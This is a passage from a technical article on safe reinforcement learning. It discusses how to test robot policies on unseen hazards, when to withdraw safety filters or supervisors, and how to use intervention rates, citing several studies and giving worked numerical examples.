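Finally, the engineers should record progress as well as failures. On held-out racing maps, *Seeing Before Colliding* reports catastrophes (safety costs above four times the limit) in 2 per cent of episodes for PPO-Lag, a common safe-learning algorithm, and in 8 per cent for its own method. But the PPO-Lag agents made almost no forward progress on those maps, much like the stay-put policy, so their lower catastrophe rate does not show that they had learned to drive more safely.

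### What studies of unseen hazards have found

The most systematic comparison used simulated patients with diabetes. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* trained eight safe-learning algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals. The researchers trained each policy on a single patient from one age group and type of diabetes, then tested it on nine unseen patients. These patients differed in traits that the policy could not observe directly, such as insulin sensitivity. The main measure was the percentage of time that blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

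Seven of the algorithms kept the training patients in the safe range 83 to 89 per cent of the time, but the unseen patients only 74 to 78 per cent, below the study's 80 per cent target. For one of them, FOCOPS, the time outside the safe range rose from about 12 to 25 per cent. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven. If the figures for the training patients are from one-day episodes, the longer run could explain some of the decline.

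The eighth algorithm, PCPO, scored 37 per cent on the training patients and 39 per cent on the unseen ones. It generalised best if judged only by the gap between these scores, but it did badly on both groups. For type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, a shield raised the score of another algorithm, CPO, by 13.5 percentage points to 95 per cent, but it raised PCPO's by only 2 points to 44 per cent. This shield adjusts the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions, so it can do little when the policy is poor. The pattern resembles the last row of the two-by-two table.

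Results are better when the new situation is a denser version of a familiar one. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* trained policies on small teams and then removed the safety filter. With robots that sensed only their surroundings, the policies had no collisions in 1,800 multi-robot episodes on the training scenes. A policy trained with three robots was tested in teams of up to twenty, but stayed free of collisions only in teams of up to eight. Training also included artificial near-collisions.

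Driving results are mixed. *Seeing Before Colliding* generated its held-out roads from random seeds not used in training. At medium difficulty, adding the vision-language model reduced the share of episodes with a catastrophe from 41 to 26 per cent, over 100 episodes per method (95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction: 5 to 26 points). At high difficulty, the share fell only from 33 to 31 per cent. Even the improved agent had a catastrophe in about a quarter of medium-difficulty episodes, so an agent can generalise better than a baseline and still be far from safe.

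Whether a supervisor itself copes with new hazards depends on how it detects them. Compton and colleagues trained their humanoid in generated buildings and then confronted it with obstacles chosen to lie outside that training. The policy did worse, but a filter restored safety without reducing the success rate. This filter calculates its safety function directly from a map of occupied space, so it does not have to recognise the obstacle. The researchers added it only after training, which means that dependence on it cannot explain the policy's failures. (The first stage of training did have a cushion of its own. If a command would have taken the simplified robot into an obstacle, the simulator let it slide along the edge.)

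A learned filter may be less reliable. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that accept a rule in words, such as which object a robot arm must not touch. In each scene, a controller drives the arm first towards the forbidden object and then towards a harmless one, so a filter that blocks everything fails the second half. With unseen rules and scenes in a grasping task, the collision rate rose from 26 to 52 per cent, and the share of attempts in which the arm reached the harmless object fell from 74 to 60 per cent. If engineers used this filter in the two-by-two design, a poor result in the supervised, held-out condition would be evidence of a weak filter at least as much as of an unsafe policy.

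MiniGridSafe is a convenient place to start testing trigger avoidance. It has slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other agents that patrol or give chase, so engineers can train with one disturbance and hold out another. Pranger and Könighofer compare training with and without a shield. On a slippery cliff, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into lava throughout training.

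### Searching for failures

A random sample of held-out layouts may miss the few that would cause a crash. Adversarial search chooses test conditions that make failure as likely as possible. Uesato and colleagues developed an early version for reinforcement learning, using the failure predictor described in the previous section. In the median case for the humanoid, the search found a fall in about 6 minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor, while random testing would have taken 77 hours.

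For the humanoid, the predictor rates a start state as more dangerous when it is unlike anything in the training data, so the search favours unfamiliar situations. The search covers only start states that could occur under the training conditions, so any failure it finds could also happen in ordinary operation. It cannot find failures caused by a hazard that was absent from training, such as a glass door when no training room had one.

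The engineers have to widen the range themselves to search for held-out failures, for example by letting the search vary the height of the boxes, the friction of the floor and the glare on the camera. A wider range brings back the problem of unfair hazards. If the search can set friction to zero, it will probably do so at once and find that the robot cannot stop. The engineers should limit each quantity to values that could occur where the robot works, and check that some controller can handle the cases the search finds.

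More recent methods use information besides the final outcome. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) train a network to score progress through each task in a series. The score must be at least zero in safe states along successful demonstrations, fall at every step until the goal, and be negative in unsafe states. It must also fall from each task to the next. They then run an agent on unseen tasks and count the states where the score breaks these conditions. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the tasks, and each violation shows where in the episode the behaviour went wrong, which a failure rate does not. However, the unsafe states stay the same across their tasks while the start and the goal move, so the results don't show whether the method can assess new types of hazard.

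*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses sampled runs to identify a region that is safe with high confidence, then bases further exploration on that region. A tester could run most of the available episodes outside it.

### What a held-out set cannot show

A policy that handles every hazard in a finite test may still fail on others. Suppose the robot copes with 20 held-out types of hazard. If they were a random sample of all the types it will ever meet, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share it cannot handle would still be about 14 per cent. Running another thousand episodes with the same 20 types would not lower that limit. Engineers also test the hazards they can think of and build, rather than a random sample, so the true share could be above that limit.

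It can also be unclear whether a hazard is new to the system. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* acknowledges that its test scenes were not in the filter's training data but probably resemble data used to train the underlying vision-language model. A result on such scenes may not carry over to a hazard unlike anything in either set of training data.

Repeated use gradually turns a held-out set into a training set. If the robot fails on glass doors and the engineers add glass doors to its training, a later pass shows only that it can handle a familiar hazard. Retesting old failures may also reveal little. In the car experiments of Uesato and colleagues, fewer than 20 of the tracks that had caused crashes in training could occur under normal conditions. None of these caused a crash when the researchers tried them again, but the targeted search still found crashes.

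The held-out set can become less useful as a test even if its hazards never enter training, because choosing between reward functions by their held-out results has the same effect as choosing between policies by their probe results. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns of this risk for its own benchmark, where researchers might improve their simulator scores without making real patients safer.

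One remedy is to keep two sets of hazards. The engineers can use the first as often as they like during development. Someone outside the team chooses the second and withholds it from them until the policy is frozen. If the policy fails on the second set, those hazards join the first, and the next candidate needs a new second set.

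## Deciding whether and when to withdraw the supervisor

Engineers who have probed a frozen policy on familiar and held-out hazards know roughly how it behaves without the supervisor. They still have to decide which results are good enough to justify withdrawing the supervisor, how fast to do it, and what to do if the robot gets worse afterwards.

### A switching rule tuned on earlier students

The automatic teacher of Turchetta and colleagues decides when to switch interventions from the student's results under the current one. With V for the average return and E for the average number of trigger visits per episode minus the cap τ, it moves to the next intervention if

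V ≥ ω₁ and E ≤ ω₂,

where ω₁ and ω₂ are thresholds. On the ice grid, reaching the goal earns 6 points and every other step costs 0.01. Take τ as 0.1, with invented thresholds of 4 for the return and 0.05 for the excess. A student with a return of 4.6 and 0.12 trigger visits per episode moves on. A student with a return of 5.5 and 0.3 visits does not, because it still needs rescuing too often. A student that never leaves the start has no trigger visits at all, but its return is below zero, so the threshold on return holds it back.

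A plan with K switches consists of K + 1 interventions and two thresholds per switch, so choosing a plan means setting 3K + 1 numbers. Turchetta and colleagues allowed two switches on the ice grid and one in the lunar-landing task, which gave them seven numbers to set in the first task and four in the second. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to select the next plan. For the ice grid, they tried 10 random plans and then 20 selected using the model, with a new student each time. Learning was noisier in the lunar-landing task, so they trained ten students on each of 14 plans and averaged the results. In both tasks, a plan's score was the return that its students earned after training, in the original environment and without the teacher.

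This unsupervised score makes the thresholds useful. V and E come from supervised episodes, so by themselves they cannot show whether a student is ready or relies on soft resets. But if students that switch at a certain excess later do badly without the supervisor, their plan scores poorly and the optimisation tries other thresholds. An engineer who picks 0.05 by hand because it looks strict has no evidence of how students that meet it will behave alone.

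On the ice grid, students trained under the optimised plan reached the goal in 96 per cent of unsupervised episodes. Students trained with one soft reset throughout succeeded in 85 per cent, and those trained under an existing rule, which Turchetta and colleagues did not tune across students, succeeded in only 57 per cent. A poor rule for changing the supervision can therefore be worse than not changing it. The comparison with the existing rule doesn't isolate the value of tuned thresholds, though, because that rule also uses part of each student's training to try out the interventions. A fairer test would use the optimised plan's two-threshold rule with thresholds chosen by hand.

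Training ends after a fixed number of steps, and the teacher is then removed altogether, regardless of the student's latest results. The tuned rule does not control when this happens. Even under the optimised plan, the standard lunar-landing students failed in about a tenth of their unsupervised tests, so the final withdrawal needs a separate test.

The tuning also maximises return, which can conflict with safety. On the ice grid, a student that falls into a hole after ten steps scores higher (about −0.1) than one that wanders safely for fifty steps (−0.5). Engineers who want to withdraw a safety supervisor should also tune the thresholds against the unsupervised failure rate F.

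Tuning requires many students and somewhere their final tests can do no harm. Turchetta and colleagues suggest tuning in simulation, then using the plan to train physical robots. This assumes that the robots learn in a similar way to the simulated students. Their plan carried over to students with noisy sensors, but they also gave those students a third more training and allowed larger penalties for breaking the caps.

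### Fixed schedules, safety budgets and probe gates

A simpler method is to reduce supervision on a schedule fixed in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that if the shield is removed suddenly, the agent will still rely on it too heavily. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that gradually falls to zero. When the shield is not applied, the agent can take a forbidden action and receive a negative reward, so it learns about the danger before the shield is removed completely.

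This schedule also reduces the intervention count even if the policy doesn't change. If p is 0.2, a policy that proposes 100 forbidden actions causes only about 20 interventions. Engineers should therefore count the forbidden proposals.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) compares schedules for a setting that controls when a recovery policy takes control of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot fell about 1,060 times during training with a linear schedule and 1,120 times with a logarithmic one, a difference well within the variation between runs. It fell about 5,800 times with a schedule of four abrupt jumps and about 30,300 times with no schedule. The shape of a smooth schedule seems to matter much less than avoiding large jumps.

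The right length for a schedule is harder to guess. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) studies a teacher that helps language-model agents with their tasks but does not supervise their safety. The best length for a linear schedule varied between three sets of tasks. An adaptive schedule did better on average than linear, cosine and step schedules, and it did substantially better than a linear schedule even when both withdrew the teacher at the same time. But *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a linear decline in a teacher's advice was easier to control and more stable than a fixed allowance. The decline ended halfway through training, so the student practised alone for the other half.

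A schedule fixed in advance keeps reducing supervision even if the learner is getting worse. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, address a similar problem with safety budgets, which limit the cost a learner can incur per episode. The budget starts low and rises during training, but it can also fall again. In one version, the algorithm compares a reference budget with the observed cost and calculates

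error = reference budget − observed cost
change in budget = K₁ × error + K₂ × (sum of recent errors),

where K₁ and K₂ set the strength of the response and a limit applies to each change. With a reference of 15, a cost of 25, K₁ at 0.1 and K₂ at 0, the budget falls by 1. On a simulated pendulum, this version had fewer violations during training than the same learning algorithm with a constant budget.

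Raising the budget gradually may improve safety during training more than it improves the safety of the final policy. In a navigation task, Sootla and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 25 in fixed steps. The cost over all of training was 1.77 per 100 steps with this schedule and 2.51 without it. The final policies had almost the same cost per episode, 24.6 with the schedule and 25.6 without, because both were trained to meet a final budget of 25.

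The costs in these experiments measure actual violations. If engineers adjusted supervision by the number of interventions instead, it would loosen whenever the learner moved into the supervisor's blind spots. A probe gate avoids this by allowing the next reduction in supervision only after a frozen policy passes a test without the supervisor.

| Method | What decides the next step | Main weakness |
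|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Amount of training | Continues even if the learner gets worse |
| Adaptive safety budget | Cost measured during training | Misses any danger that the cost does not measure |
| Thresholds tuned on earlier students | Return and trigger visits under supervision | New students may differ from the earlier ones |
| Probe gate | Failures of a frozen policy without the supervisor | Needs many episodes, and failures may do harm |

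Engineers can combine these methods, for example by using a gradual schedule during training and a probe gate before the final withdrawal.

### A staged rule for the room-crossing robot

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. The engineers will tolerate a collision in at most 1 per cent of crossings. They use foam boxes for the probes and freeze the policy before the first stage.

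| Stage | What the supervisor does | Requirement for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Intervenes as usual, except during probes | Interventions in at most 5% of 1,000 supervised crossings; arrivals in at least 90%; at most 4 collisions in 1,000 probes with familiar hazards, and at most 4 in another 1,000 with held-out hazards |
| Partial removal | Stands aside in a random tenth of crossings, then in a random half, with an emergency stop as a backstop | At most 1 collision in 300 unsupervised crossings at each level |
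| Withdrawal | Records where it would have intervened | None |

During partial removal, the engineers count each emergency stop as a collision. They restore full supervision after a second collision at either level, or after any contact with a person. They also restore it, at any stage, if the floor, the robot's load or its software changes. A policy returned to full supervision must start again at the entry stage with new probes.

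Four collisions in 1,000 probes give a 95 per cent upper limit on F of about 0.9 per cent. Requiring 300 probes without a collision would give nearly the same limit but reject more good policies. A policy that fails in 0.2 per cent of crossings has a 95 per cent chance of passing the 1,000-probe test, but only a 55 per cent chance of passing the 300-probe test. The stopping condition is also reasonably selective, since in 300 unsupervised crossings it would stop a policy with an F of 2 per cent about 98 per cent of the time and one with an F of 0.1 per cent about 4 per cent of the time.

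The limit on interventions is looser than the limit on collisions because many triggers would not lead to a collision. It is meant to keep the robot from knocking over too many foam boxes during the probes.

Suppose an early policy needed intervention in 40 per cent of crossings. The new candidate needs intervention in 30 of 1,000 crossings, or 3 per cent, and arrives in 96 per cent of them. It easily meets the requirements on interventions and arrivals. But in 1,000 probes with familiar hazards it collides 27 times, far more than the 4 the rule allows.

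According to the supervisor's recordings, the robot reached a trigger in 31 of the 1,000 probes, about as often as under supervision, so it probably doesn't behave differently when the supervisor is off. All 27 collisions followed a trigger, so when the robot does reach one, its chance of failure, h, is about 87 per cent.

The engineers therefore do not withdraw the supervisor, even partially. They could add recovery practice in simulation, then test the new policy with fresh probes. If they had relied on the thirteenfold fall in interventions and withdrawn the supervisor, a robot making 200 crossings a day would have had about five collisions a day.

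### The case for keeping the filter

This testing would be unnecessary if a reliable supervisor could stay. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that permanent filtering with a perfect filter need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually achieve. A perfect filter φ always outputs a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the robot in Ω, the largest set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever.

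With r for the reward, γ for the discount factor and V for the value of the next state s′, this means that

max over all proposals a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × E[V(s′)]} = max over safe actions a of {r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]}.

In any state, the best value the policy can get by proposing actions through the filter equals the best value it can get by choosing among safe actions. It cannot be larger, because the filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and it cannot be smaller, because the filter lets every safe action through. The two maximums therefore define the same equation for the best achievable return. That equation has only one solution, so the best return with the filter is the same as that of the best policy that never fails. A policy within ε of the best filtered return is also within ε of the best safe return, provided that the same filter stays on.

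The policy does not need internalised safety for this result, because only the filtered actions have to be safe.

The central idea of *Turning Safety into Competence*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, is to use the same filter in training and deployment. They tested this method on four-legged robots in a touchdown game, and also added the filter to policies that had trained without it. In a version of the game with an attacker and a defender, one such policy's win rate fell from 68 to 46 per cent, while its share of games without a safety violation stayed at about 69 per cent. They explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervenes often and the policies play worse. Adding a filter after training, like removing one, can therefore cause problems.

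The proof by Oh and colleagues assumes a perfect filter that does not change. Every episode must start in Ω, the robot's dynamics and rewards must stay the same over time, and the rewards must be bounded. The learning algorithm must converge, but the proof does not limit how long that takes. A filter that blocks some safe actions may still reduce performance.

Real filters may not meet these conditions. When Oh and colleagues used a learned estimate of safety, some violations still occurred in training. A filter that simulated each proposal and the backup policy's response had none in either of their tasks, but it relied on the robot being safe once it stopped. *FAITH*, which also keeps its filter at deployment, says that its learned filter only approximates the ideal one and that its theoretical result does not guarantee that the deployed controller is safe. With its filter on, Wu and colleagues'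 robot committed a safety violation in 10 per cent of simulated touchdown games between equal players.

Sometimes the filter cannot stay in place because it depends on laboratory equipment, needs too much computing time or requires a person to watch. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* adds that a shield may be too cautious for a task where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous. Removing the shield can also simplify a formal analysis of the agent.

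If a fast and accurate filter is available, it is usually better to keep it. A policy that has itself learned to be safe is still useful as a second layer of protection. If the filter's sensor fails in 1 per cent of crossings and the policy alone collides in 30 per cent, sensor failures lead to collisions in about 0.3 per cent of all crossings. If the policy alone collides in only 2 per cent, the figure is 0.02 per cent.

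### Good uses of the intervention rate

The intervention rate directly measures much of the work of supervision. A robot that needs three takeovers an hour, at two minutes each, uses six minutes of an operator's time per hour, so ten such robots would keep one operator fully occupied. If each robot needed one takeover an hour, the operator could in principle handle thirty. To estimate this workload, engineers should count every intervention, including false alarms and repeated interventions within an episode.

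The rate also helps in judging how smoothly a robot moves. Oh and colleagues describe "chattering", in which the robot oscillates because the policy repeatedly proposes unsafe actions and the filter overrides them. For this purpose, the shrinking corrections to Zhou and colleagues' drifting car are good evidence that the policy and the filter were working together better.

A rising rate can serve as an early warning. If the policy is frozen and the supervisor has not changed, a sustained rise means that something else has changed, such as the floor, the brakes or the layout of the room. A robot that normally needs intervention in 2 per cent of crossings should need about 4 interventions in 200 crossings. If it needs 12, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than 1 in 1,000, and the engineers should investigate before there is a collision. After withdrawal, they can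 get the same warning by leaving the supervisor in shadow mode. They should also investigate an unexplained fall, because a dirty sensor can cause one.
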